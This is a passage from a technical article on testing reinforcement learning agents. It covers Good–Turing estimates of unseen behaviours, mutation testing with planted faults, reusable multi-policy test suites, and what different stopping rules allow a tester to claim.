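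To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability of behaviour $i$ in one test. After $n$ tests, the probability that the next one shows a new behaviour is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, since the behaviour must be absent from the first $n$ tests and then occur. Among $n+1$ tests, the expected number of behaviours that occur exactly once is $(n+1)\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The probability of a new behaviour is therefore this expected number divided by $n+1$, and for large $n$, dividing by $n$ instead makes little difference.

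The tester can apply the rule without knowing how many behaviours exist, but can't use it to work out that number. The 5% could consist of ten behaviours with a probability of 0.5% each or 5,000 with a probability of 0.001% each, and most of them may be harmless. To estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, the tester should count only the kinds of failure seen exactly once. If there are two in 200 tests, the chance is about 1%. If there are none, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic because a failure with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not occurring in 200 tests.

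The tester also has to define the behaviours sensibly. If moving a car by a centimetre counts as a new behaviour, every test is unique and the estimate is always 100%.

The derivation assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution, and a fuzzer breaks this assumption. Suppose the first 50 tests are random and 10 behaviours occur once each, so the estimate is 20%. The fuzzer then runs 150 tests on small changes to the configurations that produced those 10 behaviours, and each behaviour occurs again. If nothing new turns up, the estimate falls to zero, although the next random test still has about a 20% chance of showing something new. A search for novelty can make the estimate too high, because it avoids repeating behaviours and leaves many that have occurred only once. Testers can avoid both errors by running a separate random sample alongside the search and applying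 the rule only to that sample.

Even a random sample describes only the distribution it came from, so a sample of summer drives can't be used to estimate how many new behaviours will appear on ice.

### Planting faults to check the tests

If a suite finds nothing wrong, either the agent is good or the tests are weak. Mutation testing helps tell which. The tester introduces faults, for example by making an agent discount future rewards too heavily during training, and counts how many the suite detects.

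Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the planted faults in *μPRL* on real mistakes in public reinforcement learning projects. These faults distinguished strong test generators from weak ones. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that tests in modified environments exposed faults that did not show up in the agent's training environment. A faulty agent may therefore behave normally under familiar conditions, which is a good reason to test edge cases.

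The same study found that the result depends on what counts as detecting a fault. Two agents from the same training program can differ by chance, so the tester has to compare groups of agents. Suppose normal agents average 200 points and faulty ones 185, with a standard deviation of 30 in each group. A rule that requires a 10% drop misses the fault. A statistical comparison would usually miss it with 20 agents per group but would probably detect it with 50.

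Testers can also use planted faults to estimate roughly how many real ones are left. If a suite catches 18 of 20 planted faults and 9 real ones, and both types are equally easy to catch, there were about 10 real faults, so about one is still undetected. If the real faults are harder to catch, this estimate is too low.

### Tests that remain useful for other policies

A test suite built to make one agent fail may be of little use for testing the next version. Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), the method in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, runs each candidate test on a set of trained policies. The test's difficulty is the fraction of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail, since the test may then be unsolvable. With 15 policies, a test that 12 of them fail scores 0.8. As in quality-diversity search, MPTCS divides the tests into cells and keeps only the most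 difficult one in each.

The researchers tried this on small versions of four Atari games and measured the results on 20 policies that were not used in the selection. MDPFuzz generated the candidate tests by searching for failures of a single policy. On average, these tests caused 24% of the other policies to fail in Breakout and 88% in Space Invaders. Selecting among them with MPTCS raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game.

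In Space Invaders, the cells kept the suite from filling up with near-copies. With a suite of just the 2,500 hardest tests, the policies encountered about 2 different observations per test, compared with 31 under MPTCS. The cells did not help in Breakout.

Running 15 policies on every candidate takes 15 times as many episodes. The rule about solvable tests also discards any situation in which every policy in the set fails. Some of these situations are impossible, but others may expose weaknesses that all the policies share, especially since they all learned with the same algorithm. In Space Invaders, 62% of the tests that the single policy had failed were ones that no policy in the set could pass. A planner or a human player could check a sample of them to see whether they are solvable.

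### When to stop

Testers can stop for many reasons, and the reason limits what they can claim afterwards.

| The tester stops when | Justified claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The time runs out | The agent fails in the situations found | The oracle is right |
| A fixed number of random tests, say 3,000, have all passed | With 95% confidence, the agent fails in at most 0.1% of episodes | The tests follow the operating distribution |
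| A suite that covers every pair of values has passed | No pair of the listed values always causes a failure | The oracle is right |
| The tests have activated 90% of the neurons | The tests activated 90% of the neurons | None, but the claim is not about failures |
| The Good–Turing estimate falls below 1% | The next test has roughly a 1% chance of showing a new behaviour | The tests are a random sample from one distribution |
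| The suite catches 18 of 20 planted faults | The suite detects most faults of this type | Real faults resemble the planted ones |

Another common rule is to stop when new failures become scarce. This works only if the tester counts kinds of failure rather than individual failures. In the BipedalWalker comparison by Kang and colleagues, random testing found 8,026 unique crashes in 12 hours. At a constant rate, the area under the curve of cumulative crashes against time would be half of 8,026 × 12, or about 48,200. The reported area is 48,400, so the rate hardly fell. Because near-copies count as unique crashes, a tester could keep finding new ones almost indefinitely.

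A search that finds few new failures may also have stalled, as CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz did on BipedalWalker while random testing was still finding crashes.

The rule for clean test runs doesn't hold if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. For example, a tester might run random tests until 300 in a row pass, then ignore the earlier tests and claim a failure rate of at most 1%. An agent that fails in 1.5% of episodes will eventually produce such a run, after about 6,100 tests on average, which take ten minutes in BipedalWalker. Those tests would include about 90 failures, and counting them all would give an estimate close to the true rate.
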